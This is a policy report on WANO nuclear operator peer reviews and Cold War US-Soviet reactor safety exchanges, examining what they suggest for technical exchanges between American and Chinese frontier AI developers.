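# Operator peer review between geopolitical rivals and the prospects for exchanges between American and Chinese AI developers

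## Operator peer review and the question for AI developers

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) is a not-for-profit association of operators, the companies and state enterprises that run nuclear power plants. Operators are distinct from their governments and from the regulators that license their reactors. WANO's central activity is peer review, in which staff from several operators inspect another operator's working practices and report their findings to it. American, European, Russian and Chinese operators all belong, whatever the state of relations between their governments. American and Chinese companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence are in a somewhat similar position. They and their governments are rivals, and each side has reason to worry about what might go wrong in the other's laboratories.

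WANO has more than 125 members with more than 460 reactors between them. *Operators*, an overview of industry networks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear energy, states that every organisation that operates a nuclear plant is a member. It also describes WANO as having no regulatory role and no direct association with governments, though several large members are state-owned. WANO's governing board includes the head of Rosenergoatom, Russia's state operator, the general manager of China National Nuclear Power, and the president of the American operators' own safety institute.

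An operator joins WANO through a regional centre, which organises its reviews. WANO has four centres, in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo, and a head office in London, and is working towards a fifth centre in Shanghai. An operator's location does not determine which centre it joins. The member list of WANO's *Atlanta Centre* includes China Huaneng Group and China's State Power Investment Corporation, along with Duke Energy, Constellation and most of the other American utilities that run reactors. World Nuclear News' *WANO looks to build on achievements as nuclear capacity grows* describes WANO's mission as maximising safety and reliability "independent of geopolitical and national boundaries".

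The accident at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, brought operators from hostile states together. A reactor exploded there in April 1986, and the world's operators founded WANO at a meeting in Moscow on 15 May 1989. By WANO's own account, operators learned from Chernobyl that they could no longer look only to their own company or country, because "an event at one plant impacted every plant". WANO (2026) repeated the point in its statement on the fortieth anniversary of the accident.

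A nuclear accident can harm operators elsewhere even if no fallout reaches them. Jeff Place is an executive of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the safety body that American operators set up after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. In the interview *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), he said that utilities depend on a social licence to run their plants, and that a significant event at any plant makes trouble for the whole industry. INPO sends people to help plants and WANO offices abroad in large part to "de-risk any poor performance around the globe" that could affect other stations. Operators can act on this self-interest without trusting one another's governments, provided they believe that a rival's accident would hurt them too, as most did after the Chernobyl accident of 1986.

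### A standard plant review

WANO based its reviews on INPO's, which were already well established in the United States. It began with a voluntary pilot programme in 1991, and an international team carried out the first review at Paks in Hungary in 1992. Members must now host reviews. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, WANO moved towards reviewing each plant every four years, with a follow-up after two years. Its members have completed more than 1,000 reviews in 35 years, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative*.

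Alexey Kovynev, a former shift supervisor at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant who first served on a review team in 2013, described the procedure a year later in Nuclear Engineering International. The host station confirms a date, and WANO then assembles a team. The leader must have held the rank of plant manager or similar and have at least ten years in the industry. Up to 25 reviewers join, each with at least five years' experience and a post such as shift manager or department head. They come from several countries and, where possible, from every regional centre. The leader and a few others make a preliminary visit. About six months before the review, the station sends the reviewers its plant layout, organisation charts, procedures, testing schedules, performance figures, analyses of past events and self-assessment results.

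The team then spends at least ten long working days on site. Wahlström, Wilpert and Rollenhagen (2003) studied the process for a European research project on how nuclear organisations learn. Their paper, *Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process*, describes a week of training and familiarisation, a week mostly of observation, and a final week in which the reviewers sort what they have seen and draft an interim report.

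Reviewers usually work in pairs, each pair taking an area such as operations, maintenance, chemistry, training or radiological protection. The station assigns a counterpart for each area, who answers most of the reviewers' questions. The reviewers also interview staff, check records and watch people at work, including control-room crews on the simulator. The team compares findings every day, and the host's representatives check in separate meetings that the reviewers have recorded the facts correctly. Interpreters help, though Kovynev still calls language a serious obstacle.

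Reviewers compare a station with a written standard, WANO's Performance Objectives and Criteria, which Kovynev likens to a description of an ideal nuclear station. WANO's *Performance Objectives Factsheet* (2024) presents the objectives as standards for every reactor technology and every culture. But Wahlström and colleagues pointed out that reviewers start from what they see at the plant and judge it largely by a tacit sense of good practice that they bring from their own plants. They thought that establishing explicit norms was perhaps the largest methodological challenge in the process. A younger field that wanted to copy the method would therefore need reviewers with years of comparable experience at least as much as it would need a checklist.

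Where practice falls short of the criteria, the team writes an "area for improvement", which sets out the gap, the facts behind it, its actual or possible consequences and its likely causes. The team also records strengths that other plants could copy. Station managers go over the facts with the team in a final briefing, and the operator's chief executive hears the main findings in person at an exit meeting. The operator is responsible for fixing the problems, but the regional centre can help by running workshops or sending specialists. About two years later a smaller team, often including some of the original reviewers, returns to check whether the corrective actions have worked. WANO now also collects around 60 indicators from its members' units every quarter, including the size of maintenance backlogs, to detect any decline between visits.

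The report goes to the operator and to the regional centres. Kovynev says it is kept secret because reviewers depend on what ordinary plant staff tell them, and staff would tell them less, and less reliably, if the exchange became public. WANO does not comment on reviews to outsiders, but the operator can. World Nuclear News' *Peer review of floating nuclear plant* (2026) reported that Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, announced in July 2026 that a WANO team had found fewer areas for improvement at its floating plant than in 2022. Rosatom did not have to publish what those areas were. Outsiders, including foreign governments, learn only what the operator chooses to release.

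Reviewers are supposed to act as partners, not inspectors, but hosts do not always feel the difference. Kovynev admits that nobody who likes their job enjoys having it reviewed, and Wahlström and colleagues found that many people at host plants saw the review as just another burden.

### Government inspection and arms-control verification

A government inspector has powers that a visiting peer lacks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) grades inspection findings by colour, from green through white and yellow to red as the risk rises, and ties them to enforcement. The NRC's public list of serious cases since 1996, *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Reactor Licensees*, includes violations, fines and orders that modify, suspend or revoke a licence. Peer reviewers cannot impose such sanctions, but they hold a plant to standards that go beyond what the law requires. Wahlström and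 colleagues thought that the threat of intervention made regulators' reviews quite formal, which suggests that people are guarded in what they say to regulators.

The IAEA runs a gentler kind of official review. Its Operational Safety Review Teams visit a plant at the host state's request and cover much the same ground as WANO. *IAEA mission sees commitment to safety at Shin Kori 2* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reported that one team, which included Chinese and American experts, spent 16 days at that South Korean plant. The team's main finding, a clear commitment to operational safety, was public by 18 November. So specialists from the two countries can already inspect a reactor together as part of an intergovernmental review. Wahlström and colleagues saw a drawback in that the reports tend to be diplomatic in practice, because governments agree to the missions and the results often become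 public.

Arms-control verification, unlike operator peer review, checks whether a state is keeping a promise. The nearest nuclear example is IAEA safeguards, which test a state's compliance with its legal commitment not to divert nuclear material to weapons. According to the IAEA, inspectors count and weigh material, compare the totals with what the state has declared, and swab surfaces for traces of undeclared activity. Seals, cameras and satellite images provide further checks. The agency draws conclusions about each state every year and reports them to its Board of Governors. Even here, the United States, Russia and China have kept some discretion. As recognised nuclear-weapon states, they offer facilities for inspection voluntarily, and the agency selects from those.

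A WANO team has none of this apparatus. The station prepares the documents that the reviewers read and appoints the people who answer most of their questions, so a peer review would be a poor way to catch an operator who meant to deceive. It works best for finding weaknesses that the host wants to know about.

### Frontier developers in the United States and China

A frontier developer is a company or laboratory that trains AI models near the limit of current capability. As of December 2026, the leading American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Chinese field is wider. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*, mentions DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax. The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* describes three major companies from other parts of the Chinese technology industry that have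 started building their own large language models. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American developers with a changing group of dozens of Chinese ones.

This makes WANO harder to imitate, because its members include every operator that could have a reactor accident. An exchange with two or three Chinese developers might well leave out next year's leading developer.

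Rivals can already learn some of what they want to know about each other by testing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. *Open-weight models*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, features an October 2026 report on how much such testing can uncover. In the report, Zhipu's model GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. Outsiders can learn this without visiting Zhipu. By Epoch AI's measure, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by only about four months on average since January 2026. But downloaded parameters do not show the working practices that a peer review examines, such as how a developer guards its unreleased models, what it tests before a release, and what its staff do when an experiment goes wrong.

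It is much less clear whether a look at them would calm anyone in Washington or Beijing. Reassurance here means giving a rival government evidence that lowers its fear of hostile intent or of a dangerous accident. WANO did not design its reviews for that purpose, and the confidentiality that gets plant staff to talk also keeps the findings from governments that might want them. Wahlström and colleagues saw a similar problem when they considered using peer reviews to win over the public. They feared that the reviews would lose their focus and that confidentiality would become harder to keep, although they allowed that carefully releasing some information could build trust.

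Commercial rivalry makes the comparison harder still. Nuclear operators mostly sell electricity in their own countries, and they lose little by showing a foreign colleague how they plan maintenance. WANO also doesn't give design advice, although Nuclear Plant Journal (2018) notes that its reviews use high-level design information as background. Companies that design new reactors compete with one another and are warier of sharing. Place told Gallier that INPO was drawing up nondisclosure agreements with some of them just to have a conversation. AI developers look more like these companies than like operators, since the methods they would discuss are a large part of what they have to sell.

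An exchange between frontier developers could be as thorough as a WANO review, or it could be a less formal exchange visit, in which staff of one organisation go to another to compare practices. In either form, could technical exchanges between American and Chinese developers reassure their governments, and what do law and security rule out?

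## Reviews and exchange visits between Western and Soviet nuclear operators

American and Soviet reactor specialists visited each other long before Chernobyl. In 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, took a delegation to the Soviet Union for eleven days. According to an account in NRC records, Seaborg then invited his Soviet counterpart, Andronik Petrosyants, to bring a team to the United States. Petrosyants accepted, but did not say who would come or which installations they wanted to see.

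In December 1976, Petrosyants, who still headed the Soviet atomic energy committee, and an American official signed a record calling for an early exchange of visits on the safety of light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as coolant. An American team spent two weeks in the Soviet Union in February 1978. The Soviet return visit lasted from 26 March to 9 April, according to the NRC's *Protocol Memorandum of the Visit of the USSR Delegation* (1978).

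The exchanges stopped when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. The break was not caused by a reactor safety problem and did not make either side's reactors safer. Discussions resumed only after the 1985 summit between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. NRC historian Thomas Wellock recounts this history in *Melting Ice with the Peaceful Atom*.

Chernobyl gave both sides a stronger reason to talk. After meeting American experts soon after the accident, Petrosyants said he hoped they had "broken the ice of mistrust". In March 1987 Frederick Bernthal, an NRC commissioner, and nine other American officials spent two weeks in the Soviet Union. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Seen Reassessing Nuclear Safety* described this as the first visit by American experts to Soviet nuclear facilities in ten years. Three of the officials went to Chernobyl. But the delegation reported that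 Soviet experts were not eager to discuss formal cooperation and agreed only to more talks.

### The 1988 memorandum and its opponents

In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev jointly called for an agreement on reactor safety. Four months later, on the second anniversary of the Chernobyl accident, NRC chairman Lando Zech and a Soviet counterpart signed a memorandum at the State Department. The memorandum created a joint committee and ten working groups on regulation, operations, research and radiation protection. West Germany had its own safety agreement with the Soviet Union by early 1989, according to a letter from the NRC to the German environment minister.

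Some American officials thought the negotiations were a trap. Carol Kessler, who worked for the NRC and the State Department, recalled strong opposition from the military. At one interagency meeting, an officer stood on a chair and told the others they were ruining their grandchildren's lives by negotiating with the Soviets.

A more precise objection appears in an Energy Department memo of October 1989, which the NRC later released. John Easton, an assistant secretary, was proposing to help Soviet operators run their civilian plants more safely. He expected the Defense Department and others to object that this would also help the Soviet Union run its defence-related reactors. The worry was reasonable because, according to the memo, Moscow intended to put civilian and military nuclear work under a single management, and better training or maintenance habits could easily have spread from one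 to the other. AI developers should expect the same objection, because a company that learns to control its models more reliably can also sell them more easily to its country's armed forces.

The opponents did not stop the agreement, but the NRC still had to get each new activity cleared. In February 1991, more than three years after the two leaders had asked for the cooperation, the NRC assured the State Department in a letter that proposals for new initiatives would continue to go through an interagency group on Soviet science and technology, which the department chaired.

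The working groups began with documents, and around the time of their June 1989 meetings the Soviet side handed over papers that NRC (1989) lists by title. One covered equipment incidents at nuclear plants. Another explained how to keep the largest Soviet pressurised-water reactors from operating in a condition where a rise in coolant temperature increases the reactor's power.

By October 1990 the groups had moved on to joint technical work. Taylor (1990) led the American delegation at that month's meeting in Moscow and sent the record to the NRC's commissioners in *Status of US-USSR Nuclear Safety Cooperation*. Fire specialists had walked through the Zaporizhzhia plant in Soviet Ukraine in June. Another group planned to swap samples of each country's reactor-vessel steel, irradiate them in one another's reactors and compare the results. The United States was to supply its main computer codes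 for analysing how water and heat behave in an accident, and Soviet specialists would check them against their own experimental data.

The Americans also stood to gain. Radiation makes a reactor vessel brittle, and Soviet engineers had learned to restore the steel by heating it, a treatment called annealing. Fifteen engineers from the NRC and private companies were due in the Soviet Union from 1 February to 14 March 1991 to watch an annealing for the first time, with a view to using the method at home. An American official defending the exchange in Washington could cite this benefit, which did not depend on goodwill towards Moscow.

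The committee also found a simple solution to the problem of money. For a proposed exchange of fire inspectors, the two sides specified that no currency would change hands and that visitors would receive lodging and all meals.

### Two American inspectors at Zaporizhzhia

In the summer of 1989 two NRC inspectors, Leonard Callan and Philip Brochman, spent seven weeks in the Soviet Union in the first exchange of inspectors under the agreement. Callan directed reactor safety at one of the NRC's regional offices, and Brochman was the agency's senior resident inspector at the Clinton plant in Illinois. They were regulators, but they saw a working plant for far longer than most visiting operators did. *Final Trip Report on Inspector Exchange with the USSR* (Callan and Brochman, 1990) describes their itinerary, impressions and complaints in some detail.

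Their modest written objectives were to understand the Soviet system well enough to describe it accurately to colleagues at home, to look for practices that either country might copy, and to explain how American inspectors did their job.

The visitors spent about four weeks of the trip at Zaporizhzhia, where four pressurised-water reactors were operational, a fifth was starting up and a sixth was under construction. They also met the Soviet regulator's staff in Moscow and Kyiv, rested for nine days in Leningrad and toured Chernobyl for a day.

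At Zaporizhzhia they followed the resident Soviet inspectors on their rounds. They went inside three reactor containments, several control rooms and the rooms containing the automatic shutdown equipment. On 20 July they were in the control room of Unit 5 when its operators started the reactor's first chain reaction. Their hosts also showed them the Soviet regulator's inspection procedures, which were much less detailed than the NRC's.

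The visitors found the control-room operators alert and professional but were uneasy about how they worked. Soviet operators memorised their procedures. The written versions were usually kept in a locked cabinet and were so general that they were almost conceptual. Nobody used checklists or had a colleague double-check an action. The plant had no simulator, though it was buying one from an American company, and each trainee largely wrote his own training programme.

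The frankest disclosure was that the emergency cooling pumps had failed a full-scale test. If a large pipe broke, these pumps would have to draw spilled water from a sump under the reactor and return it to the core. Soviet inspectors suspected that loose fibreglass insulation would clog the sump's screens, so they made the plant run the test, and the low-pressure pumps failed within two to ten hours. Tests at other sites had similar results, and the problem might affect about 33 reactors of this design, built or under construction. The visitors also learned that Unit 1 had sunk about twice as far into the sandy ground as its design allowed, and that the plant would not look into this until it had started Unit 5.

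The report probably left readers in Washington less worried about the people at Zaporizhzhia than about the equipment. Callan and Brochman thought the Soviet inspectors were diligent and committed to safety. The seven inspectors at the site had more power than their American counterparts, since they could stop work or fine a plant manager on their own authority. But they could do little about bad design, because the regulator could not legally impose rules on the ministries it supervised without their agreement. After an accident or a near miss, investigators tended to stop once they had found somebody to blame, which left poor training or procedures uncorrected.

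The visitors also found low radiation levels inside the containments. The plant's staff attributed these to titanium filters and low-cobalt steel, and Callan and Brochman recommended that the NRC study both.

They also recommended continuing the exchange, with visits of no more than five weeks and more attention to the regulator's regional and national offices, where the regulator differed most from the NRC. They suggested that each side name its inspectors by 1 January and send the other an itinerary by 1 April. The exchange continued. American inspectors had made a second trip by October 1990, and three Soviet inspectors were in the United States from 8 January to 12 February 1991.

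Soviet journalists followed the visit closely. On 29 August, two days after the Americans left, Moscow radio announced that Unit 5 had joined the electricity grid and claimed that the NRC's inspectors had affirmed the reliability of its safety systems. Callan and Brochman, who had gone mainly to study the regulator, attached a translation of the broadcast to their report and noted that they had given no interviews for it. Their report contains no such endorsement. An AI developer that sends staff to a rival's laboratory also risks having the rival publicly claim its endorsement, so it would be sensible to agree beforehand on what each side may say in public.

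### The operators' own visits

WANO was a few months old when the inspectors came home, and American officials were already dissatisfied with exchanges between governments. Easton's memo described them as "primarily a passive exchange of information". James Watkins, the energy secretary, wanted the people who owned and ran the plants to take over the exchanges, and wrote to Zack Pate, the president of INPO, asking for help.

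Under the plan, Soviet policymakers and utility managers would first meet American executives to discuss what the United States had learned from Three Mile Island. Plant managers from each side would then visit the other's plants. Watkins also insisted on agreed milestones, and the plan included follow-up visits to check that Soviet plants were applying the lessons. The two governments signed an agreement on 16 March 1990 and ran the resulting programme under the 1988 memorandum, according to *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1991).

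WANO meanwhile organised visits too. In September 1991 Anatoly Kontsevoy, the Soviet director of its Moscow centre, went with a translator to the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska. The plant's owner, the Omaha Public Power District (OPPD), describes the visit in *Flashback Fort Calhoun classroom*. Kontsevoy toured the control room, turbine building and training centre, and watched an American team from INPO evaluate the plant, some months before WANO carried out its first plant review.

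The following summer WANO sponsored an exchange visit between the Edwin I. Hatch plant in Georgia and the Smolensk plant, about 350 kilometres west of Moscow. Smolensk had three reactors of the Chernobyl type, known as RBMKs, which use graphite to slow neutrons and water to cool the fuel. Hatch had two boiling-water reactors. *The Hatch-Smolensk exchange*, in the magazine Nuclear News, names the six people Georgia Power sent in the week of 27 July 1992. Five were the managers of operations, engineering support, maintenance support, health physics and chemistry, and training and emergency preparedness. The sixth coordinated nuclear fuels and contracts. Jerald Towgood of WANO's Atlanta centre travelled with them.

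The team's makeup meant that almost every department head at Smolensk could spend the week with someone who had the same job. The reactors had little in common, but that would have mattered more to a designer than to someone who wanted to know how the other plant trained its shifts or planned its repairs. The team included no government officials. The Soviet Union had broken up the previous December.

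A longer series of visits involved Balakovo, a plant on the Volga with pressurised-water reactors. The *Soviet Plant Source Book*, an American industry reference from 1997, lists six delegations that Balakovo received through WANO between 1992 and 1996, and eleven that it sent abroad. Its staff made five trips to American plants, but only one American plant, San Onofre in California, sent people to Balakovo. The visits look more like teaching than an exchange between equals.

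San Onofre and Balakovo were also twinned, meaning that they had a standing arrangement to share experience. When five Balakovo engineers came to California in November 1993, a spokesman for San Onofre's operator said that the purpose was "not for the evaluation of the plant", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian Group Visits San Onofre Facility*. Hosts can agree to such a visit more readily than to a review, because the visitors were there to learn methods and nobody would write down San Onofre's faults afterwards.

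### What stayed off limits

Callan told a Soviet newspaper that the group had been in every area of every unit at Zaporizhzhia, and there is little sign that hosts on either side denied visitors access to any area. The two governments had already limited the exchanges when they chose the subjects. The 1988 memorandum covered only civilian reactors, excluding those that served the weapons programme. The 1989 inspectors had instructions to study pressurised-water reactors, the Soviet type closest to most American ones, and not the RBMK, the type that had exploded.

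They did see RBMKs during their day at Chernobyl, where they toured parts of the three surviving units and the room from which staff monitored the destroyed one. They could not go under the sarcophagus, the concrete and steel cover over the ruined reactor, because crews were drilling into the core. Their hosts told them that workers' radiation exposure totaled about 9,000 person-rem in 1987 and 6,000 in 1988.

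Reactor design was harder to examine through exchanges. The inspectors did not visit any of the institutes that designed Soviet reactors, and they asked for later exchanges to cover how the regulator dealt with those institutes. Exchanges between operators through WANO were no substitute, because WANO does not give design advice.

Even inside the plant, visitors depended on their hosts for much of what they learned. The low radiation dose that Callan and Brochman reported at Zaporizhzhia, about 20 person-rem a year for each unit, was a plant supervisor's figure, and they cautioned that Soviet methods of measuring doses seemed less sophisticated than American ones. The US Congress's audit office, the GAO, pointed out in *Nuclear Power Plant Safety Issues* that the IAEA's reviewers depended on the host country even for the choice of reactor. At the time of the audit, the IAEA had reviewed 13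 of the 61 Soviet-designed reactors then operating, so a government worried about a rival's worst reactor could not be sure that it had been reviewed. The IAEA also did little to check whether the plants acted on its advice.

### The first peer reviews, and what made the plants safer

WANO held its first peer review in February 1992 at Paks, a Soviet-designed plant. The reviewers praised its control-room staff, training and housekeeping. They criticised its use of procedures, its shift handovers, the tagging of equipment for safety and some overloaded cable trays.

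It is hard to show that the WANO review changed much at Paks, partly because the plant was already good and often invited inspectors. An IAEA team had given it 140 recommendations and proposals in 1988, and by early 1991 the plant had resolved or made good progress on 127 of them. Nine months after the WANO review, another IAEA team found that staff were still sometimes acting against written instructions, or without any.

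Balakovo hosted its first WANO review in 1993 and its second ten years later, according to NS Energy's *Balakovo NPP in Russia completes international safety check*. The plant is useful here because the *Soviet Plant Source Book* gives both the dates of its foreign contacts and a measure of its performance, the number of unplanned shutdowns per reactor each year.

| Year | Unplanned shutdowns per reactor-year | Foreign contacts and help |
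|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 6.3 | Yearly meetings with Germany's Biblis plant, which began in 1990 |
| 1992 | 3 | Staff visits to Spain and Sweden; first IAEA review of safety events, in October |
| 1993 | 2 | First WANO review; visits to and from San Onofre; Western European experts begin postings of six to twelve months |
| 1994, to September | 0 | Staff visits to Spain and to Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania; IAEA follow-up review |

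The IAEA team that returned in September 1994 attributed the fall to the agency's own method of analysing events, which the plant's staff had applied systematically. The dates do not fit this explanation very well, because more than half of the fall took place between 1991 and 1992, and the IAEA's first review came only in October 1992. WANO's review and the visit from San Onofre came later still.

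Contact with other operators did start early enough to have contributed to the improvement. Staff from Biblis and Balakovo had been meeting since 1990 to discuss subjects including simulator training and maintenance shutdowns. But Balakovo's reactors were new, the third having started up only in 1989, and staff usually run a reactor more smoothly as they get to know it. The country was also changing radically. Without figures from a similar plant that had no foreign visitors, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the visits. The number of unplanned shutdowns is also only a rough guide to the risk of a serious accident. Balakovo had none in 1994 up to September, yet the IAEA team was worried that its control rods were slow to drop into the core.

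The case for peer contact is strongest where the fault lay in working habits, because a shift manager can learn better ones from a counterpart at another plant and apply them at home. *Programs to Improve Nuclear Power Safety Around the World*, a survey from the mid-1990s, reports that the oldest Soviet pressurised-water plants were dealing with poor operating and maintenance procedures through twinning and other exchanges with Western plants, and that quality assurance and radiation protection had also improved.

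Other improvements needed engineers and money. After Chernobyl, RBMK plants received redesigned control rods, 24 fast-acting emergency rods, and changes to reduce the instability that had contributed to the explosion. At the oldest pressurised-water plants, a repair programme cut leakage from the structures around the reactors to about a tenth of its former rate. Visits may have helped people decide which improvements to make first, but the money had to come from elsewhere. By 1997 Western governments had funded or proposed more than 1,000 safety projects for Soviet-designed plants, at a cost of about $1.6 billion.

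The Moscow Times' *Westinghouse to Take On Reactor Risk* reported that American companies feared lawsuits if a reactor they had worked on later had an accident, and that much of the $101 million Washington had set aside for Russian and Ukrainian reactors went unspent for some time. By March 1996, the two American agencies in charge of the aid had received $208 million and spent about $89 million.

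Aid and peer contact were often parts of the same project, which makes it even harder to tell how much each contributed. In 1989 Callan and Brochman had criticised the emergency procedures at Zaporizhzhia, and Watkins had put better ones at the top of his list for the Soviet Union. In the late 1990s, the American aid programme reported that all 48 emergency instructions for Balakovo had been drafted. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's page on the programme's achievements at the plant lists them with management guidelines, simulator contracts and completed exchanges of operators. So one of the main aims of 1989 took most of a decade to reach, and American money paid for much of the work.

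After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States became an aid donor, and Russia and Ukraine became recipients with good reason to give it access. According to a record held by the NRC, the American aid programme had absorbed four of the joint committee's working groups, including those on regulation and operating experience, by the time the committee met in Kyiv in March 1993. Four more had finished or closed.

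American and Chinese AI developers are still rivals, and neither needs the other's aid. Their situation most resembles the period from 1988 to 1991, when the Soviet Union still existed and both sides were wary. The exchanges of those years led to frank conversations and shared data, and gave each side a much better picture of how the other worked, but no measured gain in safety can be credited to them.

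Soviet inspectors, for example, had found the sump-clogging fault and told their American visitors about it by August 1989. Balakovo later repaired damaged insulation to reduce the danger, and Paks, which had a related design, hired a Finnish company to build and test a sump that would not clog. But in 1997 the *Soviet Plant Source Book* still listed the problem as unresolved for reactors of the Paks type. Replacing the insulation would be expensive and might not work, and engineers were looking for a better solution.

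## Chinese and Russian operators in WANO, and the strain of war and sanctions

WANO's Moscow Centre organises the peer reviews of Russian plants. Its teams are international, but Americans and West Europeans, who visited Soviet plants fairly often around 1990, are hard to find in the Russian industry's published accounts.

The fullest list of reviewers' nationalities comes from Kursk, a plant near the Ukrainian border with Chernobyl-type reactors. Rosatom Newsletter's *WANO Peer Review Started at Kursk NPP* describes a team of 27 experts from Russia, Ukraine, Belarus, Armenia, Hungary, the Czech Republic, Romania, Brazil, Iran and Taiwan who were to spend two weeks there. The article is undated, but the review almost certainly took place before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, since Ukrainians would hardly have joined the team after it. The reviewers used a new version of WANO's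 criteria, which covered how departments worked together as well as individually, how reliable the equipment was, and how the plant kept track of the conditions its reactors must withstand.

Hungary, Romania and the Czech Republic are members of NATO, so this team crossed a military divide, and it inspected a type of reactor that the American inspectors of 1989 had been told not to study. The newsletter does not give the number of experts from each country, so the team could have had 18 Russians and one person from each of the nine foreign places. Six of the nine run reactors of Soviet or Russian design, which probably explains their presence better than any wish to bring rivals together.

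At Novovoronezh, south of Moscow, 12 experts reviewed all the operating units in 12 areas, from repairs and engineering support to radiation protection and training. Rosatom's *The Novovoronezh NPP* (2021) gives the dates as 13 to 27 August 2021. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the team had taken part in 335 peer reviews, or about 28 each, so many of its members were probably career reviewers and not plant managers on loan. The magazine does not mention their nationalities. At the final meeting, an official of the Moscow Centre gave the plant a certificate stating that the review had been successful and had followed the rules. This is a much weaker claim than saying the plant was safe, though a casual reader could miss the difference. The detailed report was to go to the management of Rosenergoatom, the plant's operator.

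The best examples of a review between rivals involve Ukraine. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and backed an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine, but Ukrainian experts kept inspecting Russian plants for several years afterwards. World Nuclear News' *Russia's Kola plant completes second WANO review* reports that a team including specialists from Russia and Ukraine spent five days at Kola checking what the plant had done about the findings of a 2017 review. Neftegaz.RU's *WANO experts score a high level of safety and reliability* describes a similar check at Smolensk by five experts from Russia, Ukraine and Armenia. These were short follow-up visits, and the Ukrainians may have worked for the Moscow Centre rather than a Ukrainian plant. Even so, they were examining the weak points of Russian reactors while Russia and Ukraine were in an armed conflict.

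There is no comparable evidence for Americans. Rosatom advertises how international its reviews are. World Nuclear News' *Leningrad II-2 passes WANO pre-start peer review* shows that it publicised the fact that the head of the Iranian atomic energy organisation's office in Russia took part in a review at the Leningrad plant. It would probably have mentioned American reviewers if it had had many. The centres also seldom worked together on a review. World Nuclear News' *Energoatom to join WANO's Paris Centre from 2022* states that the Paris and Moscow centres carried out WANO's first cross-centre review at Rovno in Ukraine in February 2017, 25 years after WANO began reviewing plants.

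The reviewers of Russian plants were therefore mostly neighbours, customers and colleagues with similar reactors. Rivals belonged to the same association, but it would be misleading to call these reviews inspections by rivals. This distinction matters when citing WANO as a precedent for exchanges between American and Chinese AI developers, because common membership is much easier to arrange than regular access to a rival's site.

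### Chinese operators and the Shanghai office

WANO has four Chinese members: China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC), China General Nuclear, State Power Investment Corporation and China Huaneng Group. State Power Investment Corporation and Huaneng belong to the Atlanta Centre, while the Tianwan plant, which is half owned by CNNC, has worked with the Moscow Centre. That choice makes technical sense because Russia supplied Tianwan's first four reactors.

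The Atlanta Centre is the closest parallel within WANO to an exchange between American and Chinese AI developers, because its review programme includes operators from both countries. But outsiders cannot learn from a member list how often Americans have inspected a Chinese plant or the reverse.

CNNC and WANO came up with the idea of a centre in China in 2013, as the Chinese industry was growing quickly. According to CNNC, WANO's council later voted unanimously at a meeting in Paris to locate its fifth centre in Shanghai, subject to approval by a plenary session. China's central ministries and Shanghai's city government promoted the plan, and CNNC presented it as a way of carrying out President Xi Jinping's call for "an active involvement in global governance". A Chinese AI developer would probably look for similar government support before joining an exchange.

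WANO's members eventually approved something more modest. On 21 February 2019, at an assembly in South Africa, they voted to set up a branch office and support centre in Shanghai. World Nuclear News' *WANO to open branch office in China* describes three phases:

1. A branch office with about 40 staff, under the control of WANO's London office.
2. A support centre, still under London's management but with enough skilled people to start helping the regional centres.
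3. A full regional centre, if the members vote for one at a further meeting.

The demand for reviewers was real, because WANO reviews new reactors before they start up, and about two-thirds of the world's new reactors were under construction in China and the rest of Asia, according to the WANO announcement in China Daily's *WANO’s members vote to establish a new Branch Office and Support Centre*. Peter Prozesky, then WANO's chief executive, also stressed that the office would be international and independent, and said that a diversity of views made WANO stronger on safety. The phases gave the other members several years to see whether the office was as international and independent as he had said before they had to decide on a regional centre.

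WANO completed the registration of its China branch office in April 2020. Dalton (2020), in *WANO / Safety Organisation Completes Registration Of China Branch Office*, names Joel Bohlmann as director and lists three deputies, from State Power Investment Corporation, China General Nuclear and CNNC's operating company. China General Nuclear got a deputy post even though the United States had restricted exports to the company the year before. The pandemic then delayed moving staff to Shanghai and training them at the regional centres.

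Shanghai does not have a regional centre yet. As of 2026, WANO's *Shanghai Office* describes the office as a branch of the London office. The Shanghai branch has 68 staff and a new director, Chen Hua. It is in the second of the three stages, which makes it a support centre, and it will become a regional centre only if the members vote for that. World Nuclear News' *WANO stresses importance of collaboration for nuclear growth* (2026), on the members' general meeting in Tokyo that September, does not mention such a vote. CNNC had expected Shanghai to host a general meeting in 2021, but the city will now host one in 2028.

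A regional centre in Shanghai could reduce contact between Chinese and American operators. If State Power Investment Corporation and Huaneng moved their membership there from Atlanta, they would leave the centre they share with the Americans. WANO could compensate by putting people from other centres on Shanghai's teams, but it would have to do so deliberately. The same would be true of an AI exchange with one office in each country.

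### The remote review of Tianwan 6

Tianwan's sixth reactor, a Chinese design, was nearly ready to start up when the pandemic made it hard for foreign reviewers to travel. The plant's operating company and the Moscow Centre spent November and early December 2020 looking for a way to hold the review that WANO carries out before a new reactor's first chain reaction. The China Nuclear Energy Industry Association helped them reach an agreement, and the review ran from 9 to 20 January 2021.

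World Nuclear News' *Pre-startup peer review conducted remotely at Chinese reactor* describes an assessment that local experts did on site while WANO's international experts guided them online. The local team included specialists from CNNC, China General Nuclear and State Power Investment Corporation. The plant, the on-site team and the remote team shared information throughout the review. A pre-startup review normally covers matters such as operator performance, maintenance, work management and emergency preparedness. At the closing meeting, a deputy director of the Moscow Centre and an official of the Chinese association praised the evaluators' skill.

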